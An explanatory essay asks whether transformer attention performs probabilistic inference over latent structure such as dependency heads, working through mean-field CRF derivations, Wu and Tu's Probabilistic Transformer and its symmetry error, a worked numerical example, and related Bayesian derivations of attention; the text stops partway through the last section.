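# Does Transformer Attention Carry Out Probabilistic Inference over Latent Structure, or Only Resemble It?

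## The question and the concepts it needs

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation, is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Its distinctive component is the attention layer, which updates the representation of each word with a weighted average of information from the words around it. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution. The same formula appears in approximate Bayesian inference, a family of methods for estimating the probability of hidden facts from observations. Some researchers have therefore proposed that attention layers carry out inference about hidden structure in text, such as its grammar. Alternatively, the two procedures may have little in common beyond some of their algebra.

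The sentence "Maria watched the man with binoculars" can mean that Maria is using the binoculars or that the man is carrying them. Grammarians describe the difference by the *dependency head* of "with", the word it depends on grammatically. The head is "watched" if Maria is using the binoculars and "man" if the man is carrying them. A reader who is unsure might give a probability of 0.6 to "watched" and 0.4 to "man". An attention layer also gives each word a weight for the position of "with", and the weights on "watched" and "man" could be 0.6 and 0.4 too. This match alone would not be enough to show that the layer represents the reader's uncertainty about the grammar.

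### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. An attention layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$, which gives a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

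Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dot products of longer vectors vary more widely, as Chedid explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), and the division compensates for this. The layer then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, and it averages the values $v_j$ with the resulting weights $\alpha_{ij}$:

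$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Papers usually write the operation for all positions at once, as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If "watched" scores about 0.4 higher than "man" for the query at "with", and every other word scores far lower, the weights on "watched" and "man" are about 0.6 and 0.4.

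A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own matrices. Each one is usually called an attention head, which is unrelated to a dependency head. Models that generate text from left to right also block attention to later positions, but the example assumes a model without that restriction.

The layer adds its output to the vector already at the position, and this running total is called the *residual stream*. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the internals of transformers, describes every layer as reading a linear projection of the residual stream and adding its result back. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. Information therefore passes between positions only through attention, but much of the computation happens outside the attention layers.

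### Posteriors

Bayesian inference always starts from a stated probability model. In the usual set-up, which Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe describe in *Variational Inference* (2016), there are observed variables $x$ and latent variables $z$, which nobody observes but which the model assumes lie behind the data. The prior $p(z)$ gives the probability of each latent value before the data come in. The likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ gives the probability of the data under each latent value. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*:

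$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}$$

In the example, the latent variable is the head of "with". Suppose that after "Maria watched the man with", a reader thinks the two possible heads are equally probable, and expects the next word to be "binoculars" with probability 0.03 if the head is "watched" and 0.02 if it is "man". If the next word is "binoculars", prior times likelihood is 0.015 for "watched" and 0.010 for "man", and dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The sum, 0.025, is the probability the reader should have given to "binoculars" before seeing it. Computing the same weighted average for every possible next word gives the *posterior predictive* distribution, which is what one compares with a language model's output. All these figures depend on the reader's probabilistic model, so a reader with a different prior would get different figures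 without making a mistake.

A real sentence has a latent head for every word, and the choices bear on one another. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) illustrates the general problem with the labelling of names: "New York" is a location but "New York Times" is an organisation, so a program that labels each word independently will make errors. A *conditional random field* (CRF) deals with this by scoring small groups of latent variables together:

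$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_a \Psi_a(y_a, x)$$

Each factor $\Psi_a$ measures how well the values of one group of variables, $y_a$, fit each other and the input. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the product of these factors over every possible combination of values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A CRF gives probabilities for the latent labels given the text but does not model how the text arose.

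Computing $Z(x)$ is difficult because it requires a sum over every combination of latent values. If each word of a twenty-word sentence can take any of the other nineteen as its head, there are more than $10^{25}$ combinations. Some patterns of factors allow shortcuts, but exact inference is intractable in general.

### Mean-field inference and belief propagation

Variational inference replaces the impossible sum with a search. One picks a family of simple distributions $q(z)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

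$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It contains the intractable term $\log p(x)$, but this term does not depend on $q$, so one can drop it and minimise the rest.

*Mean-field inference* uses the family in which the latent variables are all independent, $q(z) = \prod_j q_j(z_j)$, and improves the factors one at a time. With the others held fixed, the best choice for variable $j$ is

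$$q_j(z_j) \propto \exp\left\{\mathbb{E}_{-j}\left[\log p(z_j, z_{-j}, x)\right]\right\}$$

where $z_{-j}$ stands for all the other latent variables. In words: for each possible value of $z_j$, take the log-score of the whole configuration, average it over the current distributions of the other variables, exponentiate, and normalise. When $z_j$ has a finite list of values, exponentiating and normalising is exactly the softmax function. This is one source of the resemblance to attention, and Wu and Tu (2023), in *Probabilistic Transformer*, designed a CRF over dependency heads whose mean-field updates look very much like attention layers.

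Blei and colleagues note that a mean-field distribution, which treats latent variables as independent, cannot capture correlations between them and generally understates how spread out the posterior is. Suppose that "with" also has a latent meaning, "using" or "carrying", and that "using" occurs only with the head "watched" and "carrying" only with "man". The exact posterior then has two possible combinations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Two independent distributions cannot cover both without also putting some probability on the impossible combinations, which makes the divergence infinite. The best mean-field approximation therefore puts all its probability on "watched" and "using", giving the head "watched" a probability of 1 instead of 0.6. The case is extreme, but it shows that a network could carry out mean-field inference perfectly and still get the posterior wrong.

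*Belief propagation* handles this case correctly. Variables that share a factor exchange messages, each summarising what one part of the graph implies about the recipient. A message leaves out whatever the recipient sent, so that evidence doesn't go straight back to its source and get counted twice. Mean-field inference lacks this exclusion, since a variable sends the same distribution to all its neighbours. In belief propagation, the normalised product of a variable's incoming messages gives its posterior, which is exact if the links between variables form a tree. If the links form loops, evidence can still return to its source. The messages may then never converge, and when they do, the answer is in general only approximate.

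### Output match, encoding and implementation

The claim that a transformer does Bayesian inference can mean several things. The weakest version is an *output match*, where the network's predictions equal the Bayesian ones. A stronger version is *encoding*, where someone can read the posterior from the network's internal activations. The strongest is *implementation*, where the steps that cause the network's predictions are the steps of an inference algorithm.

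A statistician could compute the correct posterior over heads for each of ten thousand ambiguous sentences and print the results in a table. Anyone who looked up one of those sentences would get the right answer, but the lookup would involve no prior, likelihood or inference. A network that had memorised its training data could likewise give correct posteriors for that data without performing inference.

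Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, rule out memorisation by choosing tasks with too many cases to store. In one task, the network has to infer a hidden one-to-one pairing between two sets of 20 symbols. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such pairings, and training covers only 100,000. This design does not rule out every other shortcut. The correct prediction for a new symbol gives equal probability to every partner not yet taken, and a procedure that crossed off used partners would produce it without ever assigning a probability to a complete pairing.

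Any sufficiently good network can also be expected to produce an output match. Standard training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability given to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues set out the well-known proof that the posterior predictive is the function with the lowest expected cross-entropy. The proof doesn't depend on attention, so a network of any design that learned its task perfectly would match. A match is therefore rather weak evidence about what attention layers in particular are doing.

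Encoding is more informative because it concerns the inside of the network, but it too can hold without implementation. A posterior might be decodable from the activations while the predictions depend on something else, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without affecting it. Evidence for implementation has to come from interventions, in which researchers change the internal quantity and check that the rest of the computation responds as it would if the network were running the algorithm. There are formal accounts of what this requires.

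None of these claims is about a probability distribution over the network's trained weights, which is what "Bayesian neural network" often means in machine learning. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that their posterior is over latent variables of the task, such as the hidden pairing.

### Implied models and data-generating models

The claim that attention weights are a posterior can be true but uninformative. Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, treat the connection between a query and one of the keys as a latent variable, and the attention score as the log joint probability of that connection and the data, up to a constant. Softmax then turns the scores into the exact posterior over connections, and the layer's output is the average value under that posterior. This algebra holds for any scores, so an untrained transformer with random parameters also computes exact posteriors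 in this sense, as does a layer that puts 0.9 of the weight for "with" on "Maria".

The *implied model* is the model that one reads into the scores this way. The *data-generating model* is the process that produced the data, and researchers know it exactly only when they have made the data themselves. An implied model always exists, much as every conditional distribution is a CRF for some possibly trivial choice of factors, as *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* points out. According to Chedid, one can obtain an implied model either by declaring the weights to be probabilities or by deriving them from a prior and a likelihood with Bayes' rule. For any finite set of keys, Chedid finds a prior and a likelihood that reproduce the attention weights exactly, so the derivation is always possible in that case.

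The substantive question is which variables the attention weights concern, and whether the network uses the weights as probabilities of those variables. The answer differs between transformers. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) constructs one for data in which each token depends on an earlier token at a hidden distance. Its attention weights equal the posterior probabilities of the possible distances, and the implied model matches the one that generated the data. In the construction of *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026), attention only fetches a belief from the right position, so its weights are addresses rather than degrees of belief. The Bayesian step takes place in the feed-forward layer, which returns 0.78 when given probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 from two neighbours.

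Constructions like these show what the architecture allows, which may not be what training produces. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (2026) examines 45 trained models. Each has a single working attention layer, whose weights depend only on the tokens' positions. Because the weights don't change with the evidence in the tokens, they cannot be a posterior given that evidence. However, after this layer the residual stream contains a coordinate for which value of a hidden cause the sequence favours. The log of a posterior is a sum of contributions from the separate pieces of evidence, so if the token vectors already encode those contributions, a plain average is enough to combine them.

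Attention weights can also concern the right variable without affecting the prediction. Chedid points out that moving an amount $\delta$ of attention weight from one source to another changes a layer's output by $\delta$ times the difference between the two value vectors. If the value vectors of "watched" and "man" were identical, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce the same output as 0.4 and 0.6, so the split would make no difference to the prediction, however accurate it was as a posterior over the head of "with".

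## Deriving an attention layer from a model of dependency trees

Wu and Tu wanted a probability model of grammar that, like a transformer, could turn each word of a sentence into a representation of that word in its context. The resemblance to attention emerged only when they worked out the mean-field updates of their conditional random field, which they called the Probabilistic Transformer. In their derivation, attention weights are probabilities of dependency heads, but one step mistakenly removes part of the inference algorithm.

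### Inference algorithms as networks

Every operation in a mean-field update is differentiable, so one can run the updates for a fixed number of rounds, treat each round as a neural network layer, and learn the CRF's scores by gradient descent. Researchers call this unrolling the algorithm, and the practice is older than the transformer.

*Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2015) unrolls mean-field inference in a conditional random field (CRF) for image segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows. A conventional network first scores the possible labels of each pixel. The CRF then adds a penalty when similar pixels have incompatible labels. For every pixel, a round of inference takes a weighted sum of the other pixels' label probabilities, converts it into penalties, subtracts these from the original scores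 and applies softmax. This is fairly close to an attention layer, except that the weights follow a fixed formula for closeness in position and colour, whereas attention uses learned queries and keys. Training the network and the CRF together gave 74.7% accuracy on the Pascal VOC 2012 benchmark, the best result at the time.

Wang, Huang and Tu (2019) applied the method to grammar in *Second-Order Semantic Dependency Parsing with End-to-End Neural Networks*. They built a parser for semantic dependencies, where a word can have several heads. Their CRF has a yes-or-no variable for every possible link between two words and scores single links and pairs of links that share a word. They unrolled three rounds of mean-field inference and, separately, three rounds of belief propagation. In the basic setting, both versions reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 89.4,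 compared with 89.1 for a parser that scored each link alone.

In that parser, a recurrent neural network processed the sentence and the CRF only refined its output. The training data included correct parses. The Probabilistic Transformer has no underlying neural network, so it puts words in context through CRF inference alone, and it learns without annotated dependencies.

### The model

Each word $w_i$ in a sentence of $n$ words has two latent variables. The label $Z_i$ takes one of $d$ values and stands for the grammatical, and possibly semantic, properties of the word in this sentence. The labels have no meaning fixed in advance. The head $H_i$ is the position of the word's dependency head. The probability of a full set of labels and heads is

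$$p(z, h \mid w) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i S_{w_i,\,z_i} + \sum_i T_{z_i,\,z_{h_i}}\Big)$$

The single-word score $S_{w_i,a}$ measures how well label $a$ suits the word $w_i$ by itself. The pair score $T_{ab}$ measures how well a dependent labelled $a$ fits a head labelled $b$. In "Maria watched the man with binoculars", "with" might have one label for the sense "using" and another for "carrying". If $T$ is high for "using" with a verb head and for "carrying" with a noun head, the two sensible readings score higher than the two mixed ones.

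The model describes dependency structure but does not require the heads to form a tree. "Watched" can have "with" as its head while "with" has "watched" as its head. The basic model guarantees at least one loop, because each of the $n$ words has a head among the others, and a tree over $n$ words has only $n-1$ links. Wu and Tu also describe a version with an extra root node that can serve as a head, but they use it only to classify whole sentences.

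Because the model does not require the heads to form a tree, each word's head would be independent of the others if the labels were known, and its exact posterior would be a softmax over the scores $T_{z_i,z_j}$. Inference is difficult because the labels are unknown. The language-modelling experiments used 384 labels, which gives a twenty-word sentence more than $10^{51}$ possible labellings.

### The mean-field updates

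Let $\pi_i(a)$ be the approximate probability that word $i$ has label $a$, and let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the approximate probability that word $j$ is the head of word $i$. In the mean-field update for the head of word $i$, only the pair scores matter:

$$F_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b \pi_i(a)\,\pi_j(b)\,T_{ab}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(F_{ij})}{\sum_{r \neq i} \exp(F_{ir})}$$

$F_{ij}$ is the expected compatibility of the two words if $j$ is the head of $i$. The second formula is the softmax of an attention layer, with the word itself left out of the sum.

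The label of word $i$ appears in three kinds of score: the word's own score, the pair score with its head, and the pair scores with any words that have $i$ as *their* head. The update therefore has three terms:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \exp\Big(S_{w_i,a} + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} \sum_b T_{ab}\,\pi_j(b) + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ji} \sum_b T_{ba}\,\pi_j(b)\Big)$$

The second term carries evidence from the word's possible heads. The third carries evidence from its possible dependents, weighted by $\alpha_{ji}$, the probability that word $i$ is the head of word $j$. In the third term, the object "the man" would count as evidence that "watched" is transitive.

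The calculation starts by applying softmax to the single-word scores. Each round then updates all the heads, followed by all the labels. Wu and Tu chose this order because updating everything at once, starting from uniform heads, would make the label distributions of all the words almost identical after one round. Updating one variable at a time guarantees that the approximation never gets worse. Updating the heads in parallel keeps this guarantee because they affect one another only through the labels, but updating the labels in parallel loses it because they affect one another directly.

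The full model has several *channels*, which correspond to attention heads. Each channel has its own head variable for every word and its own table $T$, so a word can have different heads for different kinds of dependency. The channels share the same labels, and the label update adds up the messages from all channels.

### Where the queries, keys and values come from

With 384 labels, $T$ has 147,456 entries per channel. To save parameters, Wu and Tu write it as a product of two narrow matrices, $T = UV^\top$, each with $d$ rows and $r$ columns. With $r = 64$, the two matrices have 49,152 entries together. *Modeling Label Correlations for Second-Order Semantic Dependency Parsing with Mean-Field Inference* (2022) uses a similar factorisation in another mean-field parser so that the parser's running time grows with the square of sentence length instead of the cube.

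If $\pi_i$ is the vector of label probabilities for word $i$, the head score becomes

$$F_{ij} = \pi_i^\top U V^\top \pi_j = (U^\top \pi_i)^\top (V^\top \pi_j)$$

This is a dot product of a query, $U^\top \pi_i$, and a key, $V^\top \pi_j$. The message from the word's possible heads also takes a familiar form:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, T \pi_j = U \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, (V^\top \pi_j)$$

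The sum is a weighted average of values, which are the same vectors as the keys. $U$ serves as the *output matrix*, which a standard attention layer uses to convert its average back to a vector of the residual stream's length.

The Probabilistic Transformer has to scale its scores up, unlike standard attention, because averaging $T$ over many pairs of labels produces scores close to zero and nearly uniform head distributions. Wu and Tu therefore divide $F_{ij}$ by a *message weight*, which they set to $1/d$ by default. With 384 labels, this multiplies every score by 384. Only a message weight of 1 gives ordinary mean-field inference, so the default model computes sharper head distributions than mean-field inference would. Rescaling $T$ would not have the same effect, because $T$ also appears in the label update, where the message weight stays at 1. Wu and Tu justify the change with the entropic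 Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a generalisation of mean-field inference that can weight the entropies of different variables differently.

### The missing messages from dependents

The third term of the label update has no counterpart in ordinary attention. An attention layer updates position $i$ with the weights in row $i$ of the matrix $\alpha$, which sum to one. The third term uses column $i$, which holds the weight on $i$ in every other word's row, so its matrix form contains the transpose of $\alpha$. A second attention head could learn separate scores for a word's dependents, but it could not easily reproduce this term. It would normalise the scores across the possible dependents of word $i$, whereas each $\alpha_{ji}$ is normalised across the possible syntactic heads of word $j$.

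Wu and Tu remove the term by assuming that $T$ is symmetric, so that a pair of labels gets the same score whichever word is the head. They then state that the matrix of head probabilities is symmetric too. If it were, the second and third terms would be equal, and their sum would be twice the second term, which has the form of attention.

A symmetric $T$ makes the scores symmetric, $F_{ij} = F_{ji}$, but the probabilities after softmax are usually not symmetric. Softmax divides each row by its own total, and the totals usually differ because each word has different possible heads. For example, "with" may be very likely to be the head of "binoculars" because no other word suits it, while the probability for the head of "with" is split between "watched" and "man". If the probability matrix were symmetric, its columns would also sum to one, so the expected number of dependents would be exactly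 one for every word. That would be odd for a grammar, since a verb often has several dependents and many words have none.

The correct simplification for a symmetric $T$ keeps both sets of weights:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{ji})\, T \pi_j$$

In models that generate text from left to right, the extra term would also need information from later positions, which the model blocks. If words can choose heads only among earlier positions, the words that choose position $i$ all come after it. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) uses a different derivation and also obtains an attention head with an additional "key-side term" when the tokens have no order.

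The assumption that $T$ is symmetric is more plausible for the transformers that Wu and Tu had in mind, which learn by filling in missing words, than for most current language models. In a trained transformer, the counterpart of $T$ is the product of the query and key matrices. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured how symmetric this product is in many language, vision and audio models by comparing the sizes of its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. It was consistently more symmetric in models that see the whole input, such as BERT, than in models that generate from left to right, such as GPT and Llama 3. They explain that training on missing words uses each word of a pair both as context and as a target, so the updates to the product are roughly symmetric. However, the attention weights would be asymmetric even if the product were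 perfectly symmetric.

### A worked example

Three words and two labels are enough to show the effect. With two words, each has only one possible head, so the head matrix is always symmetric. Let the single-word scores for labels 1 and 2 be $(1,0)$ for word 1, $(0,1)$ for word 2 and $(0,2)$ for word 3. Let $T$ be 2 for unequal labels and 0 for equal ones, so words prefer heads with the other label. There is one channel, and the message weight is 1.

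Softmax over the single-word scores gives label 1 a starting probability of 0.731 for word 1, 0.269 for word 2 and 0.119 for word 3. The head score for a pair of words is twice the probability that their labels differ, so $F_{12} = 1.214$, $F_{13} = 1.352$ and $F_{23} = 0.648$. These scores are the same in both directions, but the head probabilities are not. Word 2 is the head of word 1 with probability 0.465, because word 3 scores slightly higher. Word 1 is the head of word 2 with probability 0.638, because the only alternative, word 3, scores much lower.

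The label update is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of labels 1 and 2. Word 1 has log-odds of 1 from its own score. Its possible heads add 1.244 and its possible dependents add 1.608, for a total of 3.853 and a probability of 0.979 for label 1. The attention-like formula counts the heads' contribution twice and leaves out the dependents', which gives log-odds of 3.489 and a probability of 0.970.

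The example is small enough to compute the exact posterior by adding up all 64 combinations of labels and heads. The table gives the probability of label 1 for each word, with both updates run for one round.

| Word | Start | Attention-like update | Full mean-field update | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.879 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.276 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.119 |

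For word 1, the two updates almost agree, and the attention-like one happens to be closer to the truth. For word 2, the possible heads slightly favour label 2, by 0.038 in log-odds, while the possible dependents favour label 1 by 0.074. The full update therefore correctly raises the probability of label 1, but the attention-like update lowers it.

Both versions are overconfident about word 1, and more rounds do not help. A second round of the full update gives 0.986. The mean-field approximation's error for word 1 is about 0.10, roughly ten times the difference between the two updates. So if a network's probabilities matched the exact posterior in a case like this, that would be evidence that the network was not doing mean-field inference.

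### Other differences from a standard transformer

The two architectures differ in other ways besides the missing term. Wu and Tu compare them component by component and, apart from the mistake about symmetry, are open about the differences.

| Component | Standard transformer | Basic Probabilistic Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | Separate query, key, value and output matrices | One matrix for keys and values, another for queries and outputs |
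| Feed-forward layer | One after each attention layer | None |
| Residual connection | Each layer adds its output to the running total | Each round adds its messages to the original single-word scores |
| Normalisation | Layer norm rescales the vector | An additional softmax turns the vector into label probabilities |
| Parameters across layers | Usually different in each layer | The same in every round |
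| Attention to itself | Allowed | Zero, since a word cannot be its own head |
| Pair scores | Any product of query and key matrices | Symmetric, for the comparison with attention |
| Word order | Various position encodings | A separate $T$ for each distance between words, up to a limit |

Some of these differences are minor. For example, Wu and Tu point out that ALBERT and the Universal Transformer also share parameters across layers. The additional softmax resembles the practice of normalising a vector before each layer. The model skips this softmax in the last round because unnormalised scores made better word representations.

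The shared matrices are a stronger restriction. In a standard transformer, a word's key determines which positions attend to it, and its value determines what information they receive. The two can differ, so a position might attract attention because it holds a verb and then pass on the verb's tense. In the CRF, both come from the same pair score, so the features that make a word a suitable head are also the features it passes to its dependents.

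The residual stream differs too. A transformer can write an intermediate result into it at one layer and read the result several layers later. The CRF starts each round from the original word scores and carries over only label probabilities from the previous round. Wu and Tu suggest that returning to the original scores may even be an advantage in tasks that depend strongly on the identity of each word.

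They also warn that, despite the close connection, conclusions about their model may not carry over to transformers. For example, they note that the CRF works with shared matrices that make keys equal to values, but an ordinary transformer may perform worse on some tasks under the same restriction.

### How well the model worked

The 2023 experiments compared the Probabilistic Transformer with small transformers trained from scratch, with five runs for each result. The main test was masked language modelling, in which researchers hide some of the words, here 30%, and the model predicts them. The score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the right word, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text, the Probabilistic Transformer scored 62.86 and the transformer scored 58.43. On a subset of BLLIP, another collection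 from the same newspaper, the gap was larger, 123.18 against 101.91.

The other results were closer. The transformer scored about 0.2 percentage points higher on both part-of-speech tagging tests. The Probabilistic Transformer did somewhat better at recognising names (an F1 score of 75.47 against 74.02) and at sorting film reviews into five classes (42.77% accuracy against 40.13%). Wu and Tu also used COGS, which tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. The Probabilistic Transformer got 84.6% of sentences entirely right and the transformer 82.1%. The standard deviation across runs was about two points for each, so the difference could well be noise. In most tasks the Probabilistic Transformer had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the transformer.

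Most of the datasets had only about 10,000 to 60,000 training sentences. In preliminary tests of masked language modelling on larger datasets, the model performed significantly worse than the transformer, and Wu and Tu name the lack of a feed-forward layer as a possible cause. The model was also about three times slower in masked language modelling, despite being smaller, because of how it handles distances between words.

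These scores show that inference in a CRF can do much of what a small transformer does, but they don't show that its latent heads are grammatical, and the published case study of a Penn Treebank sentence suggests that most aren't. The model linked "she" with "said", as a grammarian would, but few of its other links matched human-designed dependency relations. It nonetheless assigned nearly every link a probability close to 1. The message weight of $1/d$ probably contributes to this by turning small differences in score into large differences in probability.

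So even in this model, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is by construction the probability that word $j$ is the head of word $i$, the "head" need not be the grammatical head. The model is trained to predict hidden words, and it can learn whatever dependencies help with that. If the attention weights of an ordinary transformer were a posterior over latent heads in the same sense, they could have just as little to do with syntax.

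### The claim of equivalence in 2026

Later accounts of the model make stronger claims. Undated slides by Wu and Tu, which cite a paper from 2024, present it as a "white-box" transformer that could help to explain existing ones. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling*. They write that the 2023 work established that self-attention plus the feed-forward block is "mathematically equivalent" to mean-field inference in a CRF, and that the transformer therefore "ceases to be a black-box neural network". Wu and Tu, who gave the earlier warning, are both co-authors of this paper.

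The largest change to the model is a replacement for the missing feed-forward layer. It comes from an appendix to the 2023 paper, where Wu and Tu give each word a further latent variable, which selects one of $m$ global topics. A matrix $B$ scores each topic against each label. Mean-field inference first computes the word's topic probabilities from its label probabilities and then sends a message back to the label:

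$$B^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}(B\,\pi_i)$$

A feed-forward layer has a similar form, $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The CRF differs in three ways. It uses a softmax instead of $\phi$, so raising one topic's probability lowers the others'. It uses the same matrix in both steps, while a feed-forward layer has two. It also computes the topic message in parallel with attention instead of after it, which the slides by Wu and Tu compare to GPT-J, a language model that runs its attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. In 2023 this version of the CRF was one of several variants that brought no significant improvement, but by 2026 it was part of the standard definition.

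Xiong and colleagues also build in *damping*, which mixes each new estimate with the previous one. This too was an optional variant in 2023. Damping resembles a residual connection, but it keeps only a fraction of the old vector at each step, while a standard residual connection keeps all of it and adds to it.

Xiong and colleagues leave out the third term, the messages from dependents, from the beginning, without assuming symmetry or doubling the second term to compensate. The 2023 model definition included the full update, and the mistaken argument about symmetry came in only for the comparison with transformers. Yet Xiong and colleagues keep pair scores that connect each word's label to the labels of its possible dependents, and mean-field inference in such a model requires messages from both sides. The shortened update is therefore not the mean-field update for the model they define,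 though it might be right for some other probability model. In the three-word example, it gives word 1 a probability of 0.904 for label 1, against 0.979 with the full update. That is closer to the exact value of 0.879, but only by accident. For word 2 it gives 0.262, which again moves in the wrong direction from 0.269.

Other parts of the match depend on loose definitions. The model defines labels as discrete, but the calculations replace each label distribution with an average vector. Depending on the version, the step that normalises this vector can be a softmax or a layer norm, which does not produce probabilities. Xiong and colleagues also state that the topic message becomes a standard feed-forward transformation if its scores belong to a Gaussian family, but they do not derive the nonlinear function. The message is linear if the label and topic variables are both Gaussian, and it still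 contains a softmax if the topics are discrete, so neither case gives the usual feed-forward layer. Keys and values also remain the same vectors.

"Equivalent" is therefore too strong a word even for the architecture that Xiong and colleagues define, and even less accurate for an ordinary transformer, whose matrices have none of these restrictions. The 2023 statement that the two computations closely resemble each other is more defensible, but it needs correcting because attention reproduces only the messages from possible heads.

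Most of the 2026 work is instead about whether the CRF view helps in designing networks. Xiong and colleagues extend the model to forecast several related quantities at once, such as temperature and humidity. Each stretch of data can depend on other times in the same series or on other series at the same time. Without further additions, the extended model had an average squared error 2% to 14% higher than that of PatchTST, a 2022 transformer, on all seven standard benchmarks.

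Xiong and colleagues see the advantage of a CRF as the ability to build in prior knowledge by editing its factors. In one artificial task, some series followed others eight steps later. Adding a factor for this delay reduced the squared error from 0.261 to 0.219 with 150 training examples, and from 0.0026 to 0.0023 with 15,000. Forbidding links between unrelated series made no difference at any sample size, which they say is because the model had already learned to ignore them.

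## Other probability models that lead to the same formula

Wu and Tu derived an attention-like formula from latent labels and dependency heads, but they had to drop the messages from dependents. Other researchers have derived attention exactly from models that contain no grammar. These models differ in what they treat as latent and in what an attention weight measures.

### Uncertain connections

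Singh and Buckley, in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, specify the probability model behind their interpretation of attention as an average over possible connections. The vectors at all positions are observed data. Each position $i$ connects to exactly one position $\phi_i$, and every possible connection has the same prior probability. A connection to position $j$ multiplies the probability of the data by $\exp(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j)$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. Dividing this factor by its sum over all positions gives the posterior probability of the connection, which is the attention weight. The value vector at $j$ is the model's expected value given a connection to $j$. The posterior is exact because the connections are the only latent variables and are independent across positions. Wu and Tu needed an approximation because their model also had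 latent labels.

The prior doesn't have to be uniform. If a word is three times as likely to connect to its neighbour as to any other word, the neighbour's score goes up by $\log 3$. Singh and Buckley interpret some position encodings, which tell a transformer about word order, as priors of this kind.

They get iterative versions of attention by making some of the vectors latent as well. Let $\mu$ be the current estimate of the latent vectors. *Collapsed* variational inference sums over the connections first and then improves $\mu$ by following the gradient of the log-probability:

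$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \ln \sum_\phi p(x, \mu, \phi) = \sum_\phi p(\phi \mid x, \mu)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \ln p(x, \mu, \phi)$$

The weights on the right are a softmax over the log joint probabilities because the derivative of the log of a sum weights each term by its share of the total. Shim (2022) uses the same fact to connect attention with the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. Singh and Buckley also give a mean-field version.

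With suitable scores, repeating the update gives the modern Hopfield network, a memory that returns the stored pattern closest to a query. If the prior is changed so that each observed vector is assigned to a latent vector, instead of each latent vector to an observed one, the result is the basic update of slot attention, a method for sorting the parts of an image into objects. The softmax then runs over the latent vectors, so the weight for each part of the image is divided among them.

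In these iterative versions, the gradient determines the values, so the value matrix cannot be learned freely. Only the derivation with observed vectors covers ordinary attention, and Singh and Buckley limit it to a single attention head. They speculate that a whole transformer might approximate the iterative kind of inference.

### A mixture of Gaussians

*Probabilistic Transformers* (Movellan and Gabbur, 2020) describes a model with a set of memory units, one per position. Each query comes from a single unit, whose identity is unobserved. Unit $j$ generates queries from a Gaussian distribution centered on its key $k_j$ and values from another Gaussian centered on its expected value $\mu_j$. The task is to find the most probable value $v$ given the query $q$.

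They solve it with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing the probabilities of the latent variable and improving the estimate of the unknown quantity. If all units have the same precisions (inverse variances) $\alpha$ for queries and $\beta$ for values, one round is

$$w_j \propto \pi_j\, e^{-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|q - k_j\|^2}\, e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|v - \mu_j\|^2}, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_j \mu_j$$

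where $\pi_j$ is the prior probability of unit $j$. Getting from here to attention takes two more assumptions.

The squared distance $\|q - k_j\|^2$ equals $\|q\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - 2q^\top k_j$, but attention uses only the dot product. The query's length is the same for every unit, so it cancels in the softmax, but the key's length does not. Movellan and Gabbur therefore give a higher prior to units with longer keys and longer expected values, by exactly the amount needed to cancel the terms that depend on those lengths.

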